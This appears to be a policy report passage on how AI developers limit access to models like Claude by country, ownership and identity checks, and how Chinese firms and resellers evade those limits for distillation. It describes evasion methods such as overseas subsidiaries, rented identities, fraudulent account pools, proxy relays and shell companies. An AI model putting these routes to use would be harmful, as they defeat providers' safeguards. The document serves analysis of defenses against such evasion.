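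Cloud platforms complicate the comparison because one platform can sell several developers' models under different rules. Anthropic (2024) already limited use to supported countries in its terms for Claude on Google's cloud. The ownership rule now applies to Claude on these platforms too, but the platform normally handles registration and billing, so Anthropic depends partly on the platform's checks. Chinese companies reportedly reached Claude through Microsoft's Azure, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. A platform can enforce Anthropic's ownership rule for Claude without applying one to its other models. Google, for example, sells Gemini to the kinds of subsidiaries that Anthropic bars.

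### The government's 50 percent rules

Anthropic's threshold resembles two US government rules. The Treasury Department's "50 percent rule" extends sanctions on blocked people and companies, whose property Americans must freeze, to any entity at least half owned by blocked parties. The Commerce Department modeled its "affiliates rule" on the Treasury's, according to *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025), by the law firm Thompson Hine. The affiliates rule extends export restrictions to companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to export licensing, or on a related list of military end users.

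| | Anthropic's rule | Treasury's 50 percent rule | Commerce's affiliates rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 50% | 50% or more | 50% or more |
| Whose ownership counts | Companies headquartered in unsupported regions | Blocked people and companies | Parties on the Entity List and certain other lists |
| Adds separate stakes together | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Covers control without majority ownership | Yes, in general terms | No | No |
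| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

A joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a French company meets both government thresholds if the Chinese partner is on the relevant list. It falls just short of Anthropic's threshold, but Anthropic could still exclude the venture if it judged that the Chinese partner controlled it.

The government rules also start from named offenders, so a Chinese company that no agency has listed can own all of a subsidiary without triggering either rule. Anthropic needs to know only where the parent has its headquarters. Its rule is therefore much broader, but a company that breaks it usually just loses service, while one that ignores the government's rules breaks federal law.

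The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued the affiliates rule on September 30, 2025. It suspended the rule on November 10 as part of a trade agreement with China, although the suspension applies to companies from every country. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to the continuing truce. The rule will return when the suspension ends unless the bureau acts again. For now, a subsidiary does not become subject to Entity List restrictions merely because a listed company owns it.

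### A chain of majority stakes

Suppose that a Chinese AI company owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, and the holding company owns 60 percent of a startup. Investors outside China own the rest of both. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company's indirect share of the startup:

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, or 36 percent

This method puts Chinese ownership of the startup well below 50 percent, so the startup may use Claude. The figure correctly describes the Chinese company's financial interest. If the startup and the holding company paid out all their profits, the Chinese company would receive $36 of every $100 in profit the startup made.

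But the Chinese company has more power over the startup than a 36 percent stake would suggest. With 60 percent of the holding company's votes, it can normally choose the directors, who decide how to vote the holding company's entire 60 percent stake in the startup. The holding company's other investors have a financial claim on part of that stake but cannot outvote the Chinese company. Tracing control link by link therefore gives the opposite answer, that the startup is covered.

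Commerce's rule traces ownership through intermediate companies by counting stakes held by listed companies and by unlisted companies that are already restricted because of their ownership (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If the Chinese company were on the Entity List, the holding company would be restricted, and its full 60 percent stake in the startup would count. The Treasury's rule works the same way.

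Anthropic has not said which method it uses, and "directly or indirectly" fits both. But its stated concern is control, which suggests it would trace the links. Multiplying the stakes would also be easy to exploit, since two 70 percent stakes in a row come to only 49 percent.

Multiplying stakes is sometimes stricter than tracing links. Suppose instead that the Chinese company owns 45 percent of a startup directly, plus 40 percent of a fund that holds another 20 percent of the startup. The company doesn't own a majority of the fund, so the link-by-link method ignores the fund's stake and counts only 45 percent. Multiplication adds 40 percent of the fund's 20 percent, or 8 points, for a total of 53 percent.

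### Two investors with 30 percent each

Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30 percent of a Singapore startup, and its founders, who live in Singapore, own the remaining 40 percent. Neither company owns a majority, but together they own 60 percent.

Both government rules add stakes together, so they would cover the startup if both investors were on the relevant list. If only one were listed, the total would be 30 percent and the rules would not apply. Anthropic's announcement refers to ownership by "companies" in the plural, which might mean that stakes are added together, but the wording is unclear.

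Anthropic's concern about pressure from the Chinese government supports adding the two investors' stakes together, because the government could pressure both at once even if they had never cooperated before. But the investors may be competitors, and neither can outvote the founders alone, so calling the startup Chinese-controlled assumes a degree of coordination that may never happen.

Whether Anthropic adds together the stakes of separate Chinese investors could affect how startups raise money. If it does, a company that is 30 percent owned by one Chinese investor could lose access to Claude by selling another 21 percent to a second. The company would have reason to ask Anthropic before closing the deal, or to take the money from someone else.

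### Minority control and hidden owners

An investor can control a company without owning most of it, for example by holding 40 percent of the shares along with the right to appoint most of the directors, or by owning a special class of shares with extra votes. The government's 50 percent rules do not cover such a company automatically, although an agency can list it by name. Anthropic's broader wording about control can cover it immediately.

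The broader wording may also be needed for companies owned by individuals. If an entrepreneur in Hangzhou personally owns all of a Singapore software company, Anthropic's 50 percent threshold does not clearly cover it, because the threshold applies to ownership by companies. The owner nevertheless controls the company from China.

This flexibility makes the rule less predictable. A startup can calculate whether it has crossed 50 percent, but it cannot be sure whether Anthropic will decide that a 35 percent investor with two board seats controls it. Anthropic has not published guidance on borderline cases.

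All these tests assume that the developer knows who the owners are. The shareholder on a company register may be a nominee, a person or firm that holds shares for someone else. The beneficial owner, the person who ultimately benefits from the shares, may not be listed. Even companies with specialist lawyers have trouble identifying owners. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) recommended that exporters use the suspension to address "ownership visibility gaps".

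Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it would verify ownership. It can require customers to help confirm their identity, but their documents may not reveal a nominee arrangement, and a shell company can be set up with no visible Chinese owner. Investigating ownership also takes longer than opening an account online, so it is practical for a large corporate contract but much less so for thousands of small accounts like those in Anthropic's distillation report. The test therefore works best against companies that are open about who owns them. For the others, its main use may be to support a fraud claim against customers that lied about their owners.

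### Effects on subsidiaries and their staff

As worded, Anthropic's rule excludes entire subsidiaries, whatever their business, so it appears to cover Riot Games, a Los Angeles video game studio wholly owned by Tencent. A Singaporean accountant at ByteDance's Singapore office would lose access to Claude at work, while a Chinese citizen at an American bank in the same city could keep it.

The US government briefly applied a nationality test instead. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic said that the government had ordered it to suspend access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer rather than trying to separate users by nationality. An ownership test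 is less disruptive because a developer can apply it to a corporate account without checking each user's nationality.

Companies and their employees have found ways around the ownership rule. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) reported in July 2026 that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had used overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude. 新智元 described two ways this can work. In the first, a Singapore subsidiary buys access and engineers in China connect to it through the company's internal network, so Anthropic sees a paying customer in Singapore. In the second, employees open personal accounts abroad and the company reimburses them, so there is no corporate owner for Anthropic to examine.

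Anthropic had barred such subsidiaries ten months before these reports, but some evidently still had access. The company acknowledged that enforcing the ban was difficult and announced new measures against the workarounds. According to 新智元, many users in the affected regions, including individual subscribers and teams, lost their accounts without warning from late June.

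## Identity verification for API customers

Country and ownership bans work only if a developer knows who its customers are. Banks have the same problem, and the law requires them to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. They must establish who a customer is before opening an account, then monitor how the customer uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily adopted parts of this process.

### From sign-up to closure

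When a company applies to use a leading model through its API, the provider first collects information about the company. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists the organization's legal name and address, its activities or intended use, and in some cases a registration or tax number and evidence that the applicant is authorized to act for it. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists a legal name, address, registration number and the applicant's photo ID. Neither list includes the company's owners, so Anthropic would have to get that information elsewhere to apply its ownership test.

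The provider then verifies what it has collected. It can check the company's details against an official business register. To verify the applicant, it can use software to check a photograph of their ID for tampering and compare the portrait with a selfie. A match is good evidence that the person in the selfie is the person on the ID, but much weaker evidence of who will use the account afterwards.

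Next, the provider compares the names with sanctions lists and its own records of banned customers. Many people share a name, and a Chinese name can have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so a person usually has to review the matches. But screening will rarely catch a banned company, because it is unlikely to apply under its own name.

The provider can also limit what customers may do until they supply more evidence. If unverified accounts could make only 500 requests a month, for example, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report would require 32,000 accounts for a month or about 2,700 for a year. A real business with a busy chatbot would hit the same limit within days, so it would need a quick way to get verified.

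After verifying a customer's identity, the provider watches for behavior that does not fit the customer. In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommended looking for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, usage out of proportion to the subscription, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. Identity records make these signals more useful. For example, a provider has good reason to question a customer that registered as a two-person accounting firm but sends 50,000 programming problems overnight.

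A provider can close an account used for distillation, but Anthropic said in February that when it banned one account in a proxy network, a new one took its place. If the provider has verified the account holder's identity, it can refuse that person another account, which forces the network to find someone else.

### What the main providers require

| Provider | Basic check for API access | Stronger check |
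|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Phone number for the first API key | Business verification, photo ID and possibly a selfie for some models and products |
| Anthropic | Accurate account and billing details | Photo ID, possibly a selfie, and business details when Anthropic asks for them |
| Google | Phone number, two-step verification and a billing account may be necessary | Higher usage tiers depend on account history |

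OpenAI introduced its "Verified Organization" status in April 2025 for access to its most advanced models. The company said it wanted to reduce unsafe use of AI, as Singh reported in Business Standard. At first, one person's ID could verify one organization every 90 days. Individuals can now verify only one account or organization. Under the old rule, someone collecting model outputs with 100 willing helpers could have verified roughly 400 organizations a year, while the current rule limits them to 100 in total.

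OpenAI requires identity verification for only some of its models and features, and a customer who fails the check keeps its existing access. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, customers have to provide a phone number only when they create their first API key. Someone willing to distill less restricted models may therefore never have to show an ID, but would still have to avoid OpenAI's other defenses.

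Anthropic began asking some consumer customers for ID and live selfies in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. It now verifies businesses too. The company uses an outside firm, Persona Identities, and says it may request verification when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Because these criteria are vague, the check is harder to avoid for someone collecting outputs for distillation, but honest customers can't predict it either.

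By February, Anthropic had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it said were the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It did not describe the new checks. Programs like these often offer discounts, free credits or looser safeguards, which would make them attractive to someone collecting outputs for distillation. Fraudulent applicants are also hard to spot, since a real startup may have no revenue or public record and may have registered only a few weeks earlier.

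Google seems to rely more on payment and account history. In *403 PERMISSION_DENIED*, the user san_okaji reported a blocked project on Google's developer forum. The reply attributed the block to automated account verification and recommended adding a billing account, verifying a phone number and turning on two-step verification. Google sets usage tiers for its Gemini API by account history, and some customers have to pay in advance. Building an account history takes time, which slows down anyone who needs thousands of new accounts, but the history doesn't establish who is paying.

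xAI, which makes the Grok models, does not appear to have published a comparable identity requirement for API customers. Grok was among the models that the September advisory listed as targets of distillation.

### Stricter checks for riskier access

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some of Claude's safeguards for approved security professionals, is the most detailed example of matching checks to risk. It has had three tiers since October 2026.

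| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business verification and a description of the security work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Proof of offensive security work, such as accreditation or a record of published vulnerabilities | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | None |

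A small testing firm without an accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access. It needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certifications, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A fraudster could fake any one of these, but faking all of them for thousands of accounts would be expensive. Anthropic generally retains data from people in the program to monitor for misuse, and can withdraw access at any time.

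The program also addresses the risk that someone other than the verified person will use the account. An API key is a string of characters that a customer can send to anyone. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will stop accepting static keys in that tier. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that since September 1, individual members of OpenAI's similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, have had to sign in with a passkey stored on a physical device. These measures make it harder to share access, but an account holder can still sign in and relay someone else's prompts.

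Both programs concern hacking rather than distillation. A developer could adapt the idea by asking for more evidence as a customer's volume grows, but the evidence would be harder to choose. Penetration testers can show a certificate, but no similar accreditation exists for customers who request millions of coding answers and promise not to train on them. Even in cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that the additional identification will not prevent all misuse.

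### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The US government has tried to require identity checks in a related industry, cloud computing. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose know-your-customer (KYC) rules for "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing power, storage and networks). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) traces the rules to this order. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report on the training of large models.

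The US Department of Commerce proposed a customer identification rule on January 29, 2024. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would have had to collect at least a name, an address, a means of payment, contact details and the network addresses the customer used. American customers would have faced some questions too, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking. The commerce secretary could have exempted some providers and could also have imposed restrictions on customers from particular countries.

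Cloud providers would also have had to report foreign customers whose transactions could result in a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. The duty would have applied when a provider had "knowledge" of such a transaction. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge included awareness of a high probability of such a transaction, and the government could infer that awareness from a provider's willful blindness.

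Even if it had taken effect, the rule would not have covered most of the conduct in the distillation reports. It concerned customers who rent computers to run software they choose, while someone who sends prompts to Claude is using a finished service. The rule might have applied later to a collector that rented American computers to train the student model, but not to one that used its own chips. In *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, VOVE ID interprets the proposal as reaching beyond conventional cloud companies, but it sells identity checks and has an interest in a broad reading.

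The department took comments until April 29, 2024, but had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID was still waiting for the final version in May 2026, and there is no sign that the department has issued or formally withdrawn it since. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks are based on Trump's own 2021 order, so the department could still revive them.

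No direct successor has appeared. The closest measure is a set of export-licensing conditions for advanced AI chips. According to VOVE ID, BIS finalized these conditions by January 2026, and they include KYC requirements. They cover the supply of chips, so they do not require a developer to identify the people who query its models.

### A hypothetical error rate

Checking every customer also produces mistakes, and fraudulent accounts are rare enough for the mistakes to matter. Consider a hypothetical provider with 5 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent (the number in Anthropic's February report). Assume that its identity check catches 90 percent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the honest ones:

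24,000 × 0.90 = 21,600 correct flags

4,976,000 × 0.001 = 4,976 wrong flags

If the check wrongly flags 1 percent of honest accounts instead, the number of wrong flags rises to 49,760.

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21,600 | 4,976 | 81% |
| 1% | 21,600 | 49,760 | 30% |

At the higher rate, the check clears 99 percent of honest customers, but seven in ten of the accounts it flags are still honest because honest accounts outnumber fraudulent ones by about 207 to 1. A provider that automatically closed every flagged account would do more harm to its customers than to the collectors.

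The provider could do better by checking only accounts that already look suspicious. Suppose its monitoring picks out 200,000 accounts, including 20,000 of the fraudulent ones. The same check, with the worse error rate, would correctly flag 18,000 accounts and wrongly flag 1,800, so 91 percent of its flags would be correct. But the provider would miss 6,000 fraudulent accounts, including 4,000 that were never checked, rather than 2,400. This is a good argument for Anthropic's practice of asking only some customers for ID.

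The 90 percent figure is probably generous, since it assumes that fraudulent accounts have something wrong with their documents.

### Forged and rented identities

OpenAI and Anthropic both require an original, physical ID to prevent forgery. They refuse scans, screenshots and photocopies, which are easy to edit. They also refuse digital driver's licenses, which is harder to justify because a modern digital license can carry a cryptographic signature from the government that issued it. Software can check that signature, but with a photograph of a plastic card, the provider has to look for visual signs of tampering.

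A collector can avoid forgery by renting a real identity. They can pay someone in a supported country to photograph their own passport, take the selfie and hand over the account, so the document is real and the face matches. If half of the 24,000 accounts in the hypothetical example used rented identities that the check could not detect, the check would catch 90 percent of the other half, or 10,800 accounts, which is 45 percent of the total.

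Verification would still make each account more expensive. If a rented identity cost $50 (again a made-up figure), 24,000 of them would cost $1.2 million. That would add substantially to the estimated $480,000 to $6 million cost of the outputs in Anthropic's report, but it would not be prohibitive for a company that hopes to save far more on research. The collector could also use a tenth as many accounts and send ten times as much traffic through each. The identities would then cost only $120,000, but each account would be much more conspicuous. Identity checks therefore work best alongside per-account usage limits that prevent a collector from concentrating its traffic.

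Providers can also restrict new accounts without checking customers' identities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) credited new methods with cutting the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn described those methods as restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning, including one that stops API accounts created after August 31 from editing the earlier context of a conversation with certain models. Because that restriction depends on when the account was created, a collector can't avoid it by passing an identity check with a rented passport.

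### Privacy and people without the right documents

Identity checks create a store of sensitive data about people who have done nothing wrong. Persona holds the IDs and selfies that Anthropic's customers submit. Anthropic sets the rules for their use, can view them when necessary, such as to review an appeal, and says it does not train models on them. Gadget Review reported that Persona also collects templates of facial geometry. These count as biometric data, and their theft would be harder to remedy than that of a password because customers cannot change their faces.

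TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried about what would happen to their data. Arlazarov (2026), in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, argues for systems that reduce how much identity data third parties receive or store. An AI provider could, for example, receive confirmation that a customer is a real person it has not banned, without receiving the passport. This would limit the damage from a breach, but the provider would have less evidence if it later wanted to sue.

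Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, doubts that identity checks would catch their intended targets. Her example is a hacker who used AI tools, including Claude Code, against South Korean banks. The security firm CrowdStrike traced a suspect through files he had left open on the internet, and a register of AI users would not have helped. The example proves little about distillation, because that suspect was barely hiding, while the collectors in Anthropic's report used thousands of false accounts. Avis also cites a researcher's worry that developers cannot catch subtler distillation without violating users' privacy. This objection is stronger, because a provider that has verified a customer's passport must still examine the customer's prompts to find out whether the customer is collecting training data.

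The document rules exclude some people as well. OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries and territories it supports. A Chinese citizen living in Germany could not use a Chinese passport, though OpenAI also accepts residence permits. Someone whose only IDs are an expired passport and a temporary paper license would fail both companies' checks, as would someone with only a digital ID.

Anthropic allows a customer who fails identity verification several attempts, and its staff will review the case if they all fail. OpenAI does not manually override results or explain individual decisions, and it offers retries or appeals only in some cases. In the forum post *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, one customer complained that OpenAI had refused access without a reason or a second chance after an outside firm accepted the ID. Complaints like this show how a wrong decision affects a customer,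 but not how often wrong decisions happen.

Delays in identity verification can also disrupt customers' work. In *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending*, a participant in a programming contest asked Google to speed up an identity check because their project had stopped working. But the error message was about an empty prepaid balance, so the identity check may not have been the cause.

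### Who should do the checking

The developer is the natural party to verify the identity of customers who buy from it directly, because it has the most to lose from distillation and can compare a customer's stated business with the prompts. However, many customers reach a model through a cloud platform or another company's product, and the party with the identity documents may then be unable to see the prompts.

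Cloud platforms have the advantage of already holding billing records and contracts, and a platform that sells several developers' models could notice one customer collecting outputs from all of them. But a platform earns money from heavy use and does not bear the loss when a customer distills someone else's model. A reseller is closest to the final user but has an even stronger reason not to check who that user is, since its whole business may consist of passing on access. The unauthorized resellers in the distillation reports were selling a way around the developers' checks, so a duty to verify customers that depended on their cooperation would achieve little.

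The 2024 proposal would have required both US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify customers' identities. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include global cloud companies, acknowledged the national security purpose of this requirement. Checks by both can cover customers that one of the companies never deals with directly, but they also mean that more companies hold copies of the same customer's passport.

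Anthropic decides which customers to admit to its cybersecurity program, even when they use Claude through another company's platform. A customer that uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft has to link its cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal and apply there. Customers of other platforms that run on Claude apply through an enrollment link. Companies in the program can use Claude to do security work for clients, but Anthropic does not yet approve products that let those clients prompt the model themselves.

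Applying the same rule to the whole API would be impractical, because many API customers pay to let other people prompt the model. A travel company with a Claude-based chatbot may have a million users, and checking the company's registration reveals nothing about them. A more workable approach would be for the developer or cloud platform to verify the company and require it to limit and monitor its own users. The developer could then demand more information, or cut off the company, if the chatbot's traffic stopped looking like questions about travel.

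## Resellers, proxy networks and shell companies

An identity check shows who opened an account, but unauthorized resellers open accounts for other people to use. Chinese developers call these businesses "transfer stations", a term that also appears in the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. A transfer station takes a customer's request, sends it to the model developer's API through one of its own accounts, and returns the answer. The model developer sees the reseller's account and network address but not the customer's.

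Legitimate aggregators also stand between customers and developers. OpenRouter, for example, gives software companies a single connection to many developers' models. According to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), legitimate aggregators have agreements with the developers and charge standard prices, while transfer stations exist to evade restrictions.

### Networks of replaceable accounts

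A reseller with many accounts can keep operating when the developer closes one. In February, Anthropic described networks that spread their traffic over many accounts, some on its own API and some on cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Using several platforms also splits up the evidence, because each cloud company can examine only the accounts it hosts.

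Qian describes a market in which some businesses supply accounts, others run the transfer stations, and others resell access to individuals. Few do all three. If a developer shuts down one transfer station, its suppliers and customers remain, so a replacement can start quickly.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds that these services create accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. Stolen keys are awkward for a developer because disabling one also interrupts the real customer's service.

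Other resellers split one subscription among several customers. This can be profitable because a flat monthly plan can cost far less than the same amount of use on the metered API. The customers may look like one very active subscriber to the developer.

### The seven companies in Anthropic's September report

Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns since February to seven Chinese AI developers.

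| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | How it got Claude's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | Two main pools of fraudulent accounts |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | Relayed its own customers' requests through a proxy network |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Relayed some of its customers' requests |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Rotated among fraudulent accounts |
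| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed saved customer conversations through proxy services |
| SenseTime | not given | not given | Bought some transcripts from data vendors |
| MiniMax | not given | not given | Ran a proxy service through a shell company |

These counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the total in Anthropic's February report. Alibaba accounts for about four fifths of them, but the counts cover different periods. DeepSeek's traffic averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than half of Alibaba's daily average of 1.6 million.

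Banning accounts achieves little when the operators have replacements ready. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by operators linked to Alibaba, they quickly moved the traffic to a second pool. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account each day. The average account in the February report had sent fewer than 700 in total.

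The campaign may also have grown after Anthropic first measured it. In a June letter to US senators, covered in Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), Anthropic counted nearly 29 million exchanges by June 5, or about 640,000 a day. The later May-to-July count leaves at least 122 million exchanges for the 56 days after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day, even if it includes all of the earlier 29 million. Either daily traffic more than tripled, or Anthropic later found activity it had missed. In both cases, its bans up to June seem to have done little to contain the campaign.

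Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Over ten days, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged about 56 requests, or fewer than six a day, so a per-account usage limit would not have caught this. The prompts would not have looked repetitive either, because they came from people with real tasks.

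The practice also exposed Moonshot's customers. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise, believing they were using Kimi, revealed internal code and live credentials, which Moonshot passed on to Anthropic. DeepSeek relayed documents from a Chinese technology company in the same way. Chinese customers and regulators might therefore have reasons to object to the practice, whatever they think of distillation.

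According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company that does not disclose its connection to MiniMax and sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to harvest customers' exchanges with those models, because the service offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a Chinese reseller could focus on American models because customers can already buy Chinese ones directly.

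Shared networks also make it harder to count each company's exchanges. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in some of the accounts Alibaba used. It expressed high confidence in its attributions but did not explain how it divided the traffic in shared accounts. If it assigned whole accounts to one company, some of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba could have come from someone else.

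### Why ordinary users keep the market going

Qian argues that the White House and Anthropic are wrong to treat the proxy market as something Chinese AI companies designed for distillation. Most of the customers she describes are students, professors, programmers, hobbyists and businesses that want to use a better model. Claude is especially popular with Chinese programmers, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites a person who works in one Beijing office building as saying that six of its about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models.

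Academic researchers have the same difficulty getting official access to the leading APIs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unauthorized resellers, points out that major AI conferences accept many papers from regions where these APIs are unavailable. The official prices can also be too high for students and individual researchers.

Transfer stations often charge 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. At a 90 percent discount, the outputs in Anthropic's February report would have cost roughly $48,000 to $600,000. The discount partly reflects fraud against the customer. Qian recounts an audit of 17 proxy services in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical benchmark, while the official version scored almost 84 percent. The reseller had apparently substituted a cheaper model.

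Some Chinese developers say that transfer stations make their real profit by selling records of their customers' conversations, though Qian could not verify how common this is. If they are right, a student's request for help with a program can become training data without the student knowing. The company that built the model then cannot rely on the user's intent to distinguish innocent traffic from traffic used for distillation.

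Ordinary customers also provide cover and revenue for networks that distillers use, and a single network can carry traffic for homework, fraud and distillation at the same time. Anthropic found that one account belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. In another case, a Chinese studio used resellers to run fake personas on a network of dating apps.

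### Replies from China

None of the seven companies appears to have publicly answered the September report in detail. There was no comment from Alibaba on the June letter, but the state-run Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, in Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). He called distillation a widely used compression technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors.

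The Chinese government gave its first direct reply on July 27, after US officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis, and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

These replies dispute how much distillation matters more than they dispute the facts about accounts. Distillation may be common, but that does not explain why a company would relay its customers' requests through 5,380 accounts. The complaint about evidence is stronger, because outsiders still cannot check Anthropic's attributions. The ministry's statement also predates the September report, so it could not address the alleged relays or the shell company.

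### Contracts with resellers

An approved reseller has reason to obey developers' limits on resale because it could lose access to the models its business depends on. The Information reported that Cursor, a popular coding tool, blocked users in China from American models after letting them use Anthropic's and Google's.

A measure like Cursor's mostly drives ordinary users to other services. A programmer in Shanghai who loses access can switch to a transfer station, which no American developer can audit. The measure still keeps distillers from hiding their requests among those of a large approved customer, which can send far more than a new account without attracting attention. But a contract has little effect on a transfer station, which either has no agreement with the developer or signed one under a false name.

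### Duties on cloud platforms and aggregators

Besides obeying limits on where they sell, cloud platforms and aggregators could help developers trace suspicious requests to individual customers. A developer could require an aggregator to label each customer's requests with a stable code that doesn't reveal the customer's name. If customer 4821 sent 60,000 programming problems overnight, the developer could ask the aggregator to investigate or block only that customer. Without such codes, the developer may have to choose between tolerating the traffic and cutting off the whole aggregator.

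This would work only if the aggregator were honest. A transfer station could give one distiller a thousand codes, or change the codes every day. The duty would therefore need audits or penalties, which are easier to impose on Amazon than on an anonymous website.

US law does not yet impose a general duty of this kind. The 2024 proposal on identity checks for cloud customers never took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the Remote Access Security Act, which was in committee in June, would restrict foreign parties' access to American technology through cloud services when that access could pose a serious risk to national security. The House bill on model extraction has a separate category for providers of account networks.

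Developers can already apply some technical restrictions across platforms. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's limits on editing the earlier context of a conversation cover accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own API. Distillers would move to another platform if a restriction covered only one.

On several models, however, accounts that predate the limits can still edit the context, which probably makes those accounts more valuable to resellers. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic applied the limits to every API account, including older ones.

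### Closing accounts in bulk

Anthropic says it tries to link suspicious accounts to a particular organization and act against them together, instead of banning them one at a time. Wallstreetcn reported that by October Anthropic had closed tens of thousands of accounts associated with distillation, some within two hours of an attack beginning.

The speed of these closures could matter more than their number. Suppose a distiller wants 3 million exchanges a day and can send 850 a day through each account. If the accounts stay open, it needs about 3,500. If the developer closes each account after two hours, each one handles only about 71 exchanges, and the distiller needs about 42,000 new accounts every day.

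Identity checks would make those replacements more expensive. Qian cites Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that verified people by scanning their irises, as the closest precedent for the price of a borrowed identity. Black-market sellers offered scans from Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30. At $30 each, 3,500 identities would cost $105,000, and 42,000 a day would cost about $1.3 million daily. Closing accounts quickly and verifying new ones would therefore be much more effective together than either would be alone.

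The real effect is probably smaller, because Anthropic closed only some accounts within two hours, does not verify every customer, and would need strict limits on new accounts to stop a distiller from sending its requests faster. The trade in identities also harms people who sell their facial scans. Qian warns that criminals can reuse the scans to open fraudulent financial accounts in the sellers' names.

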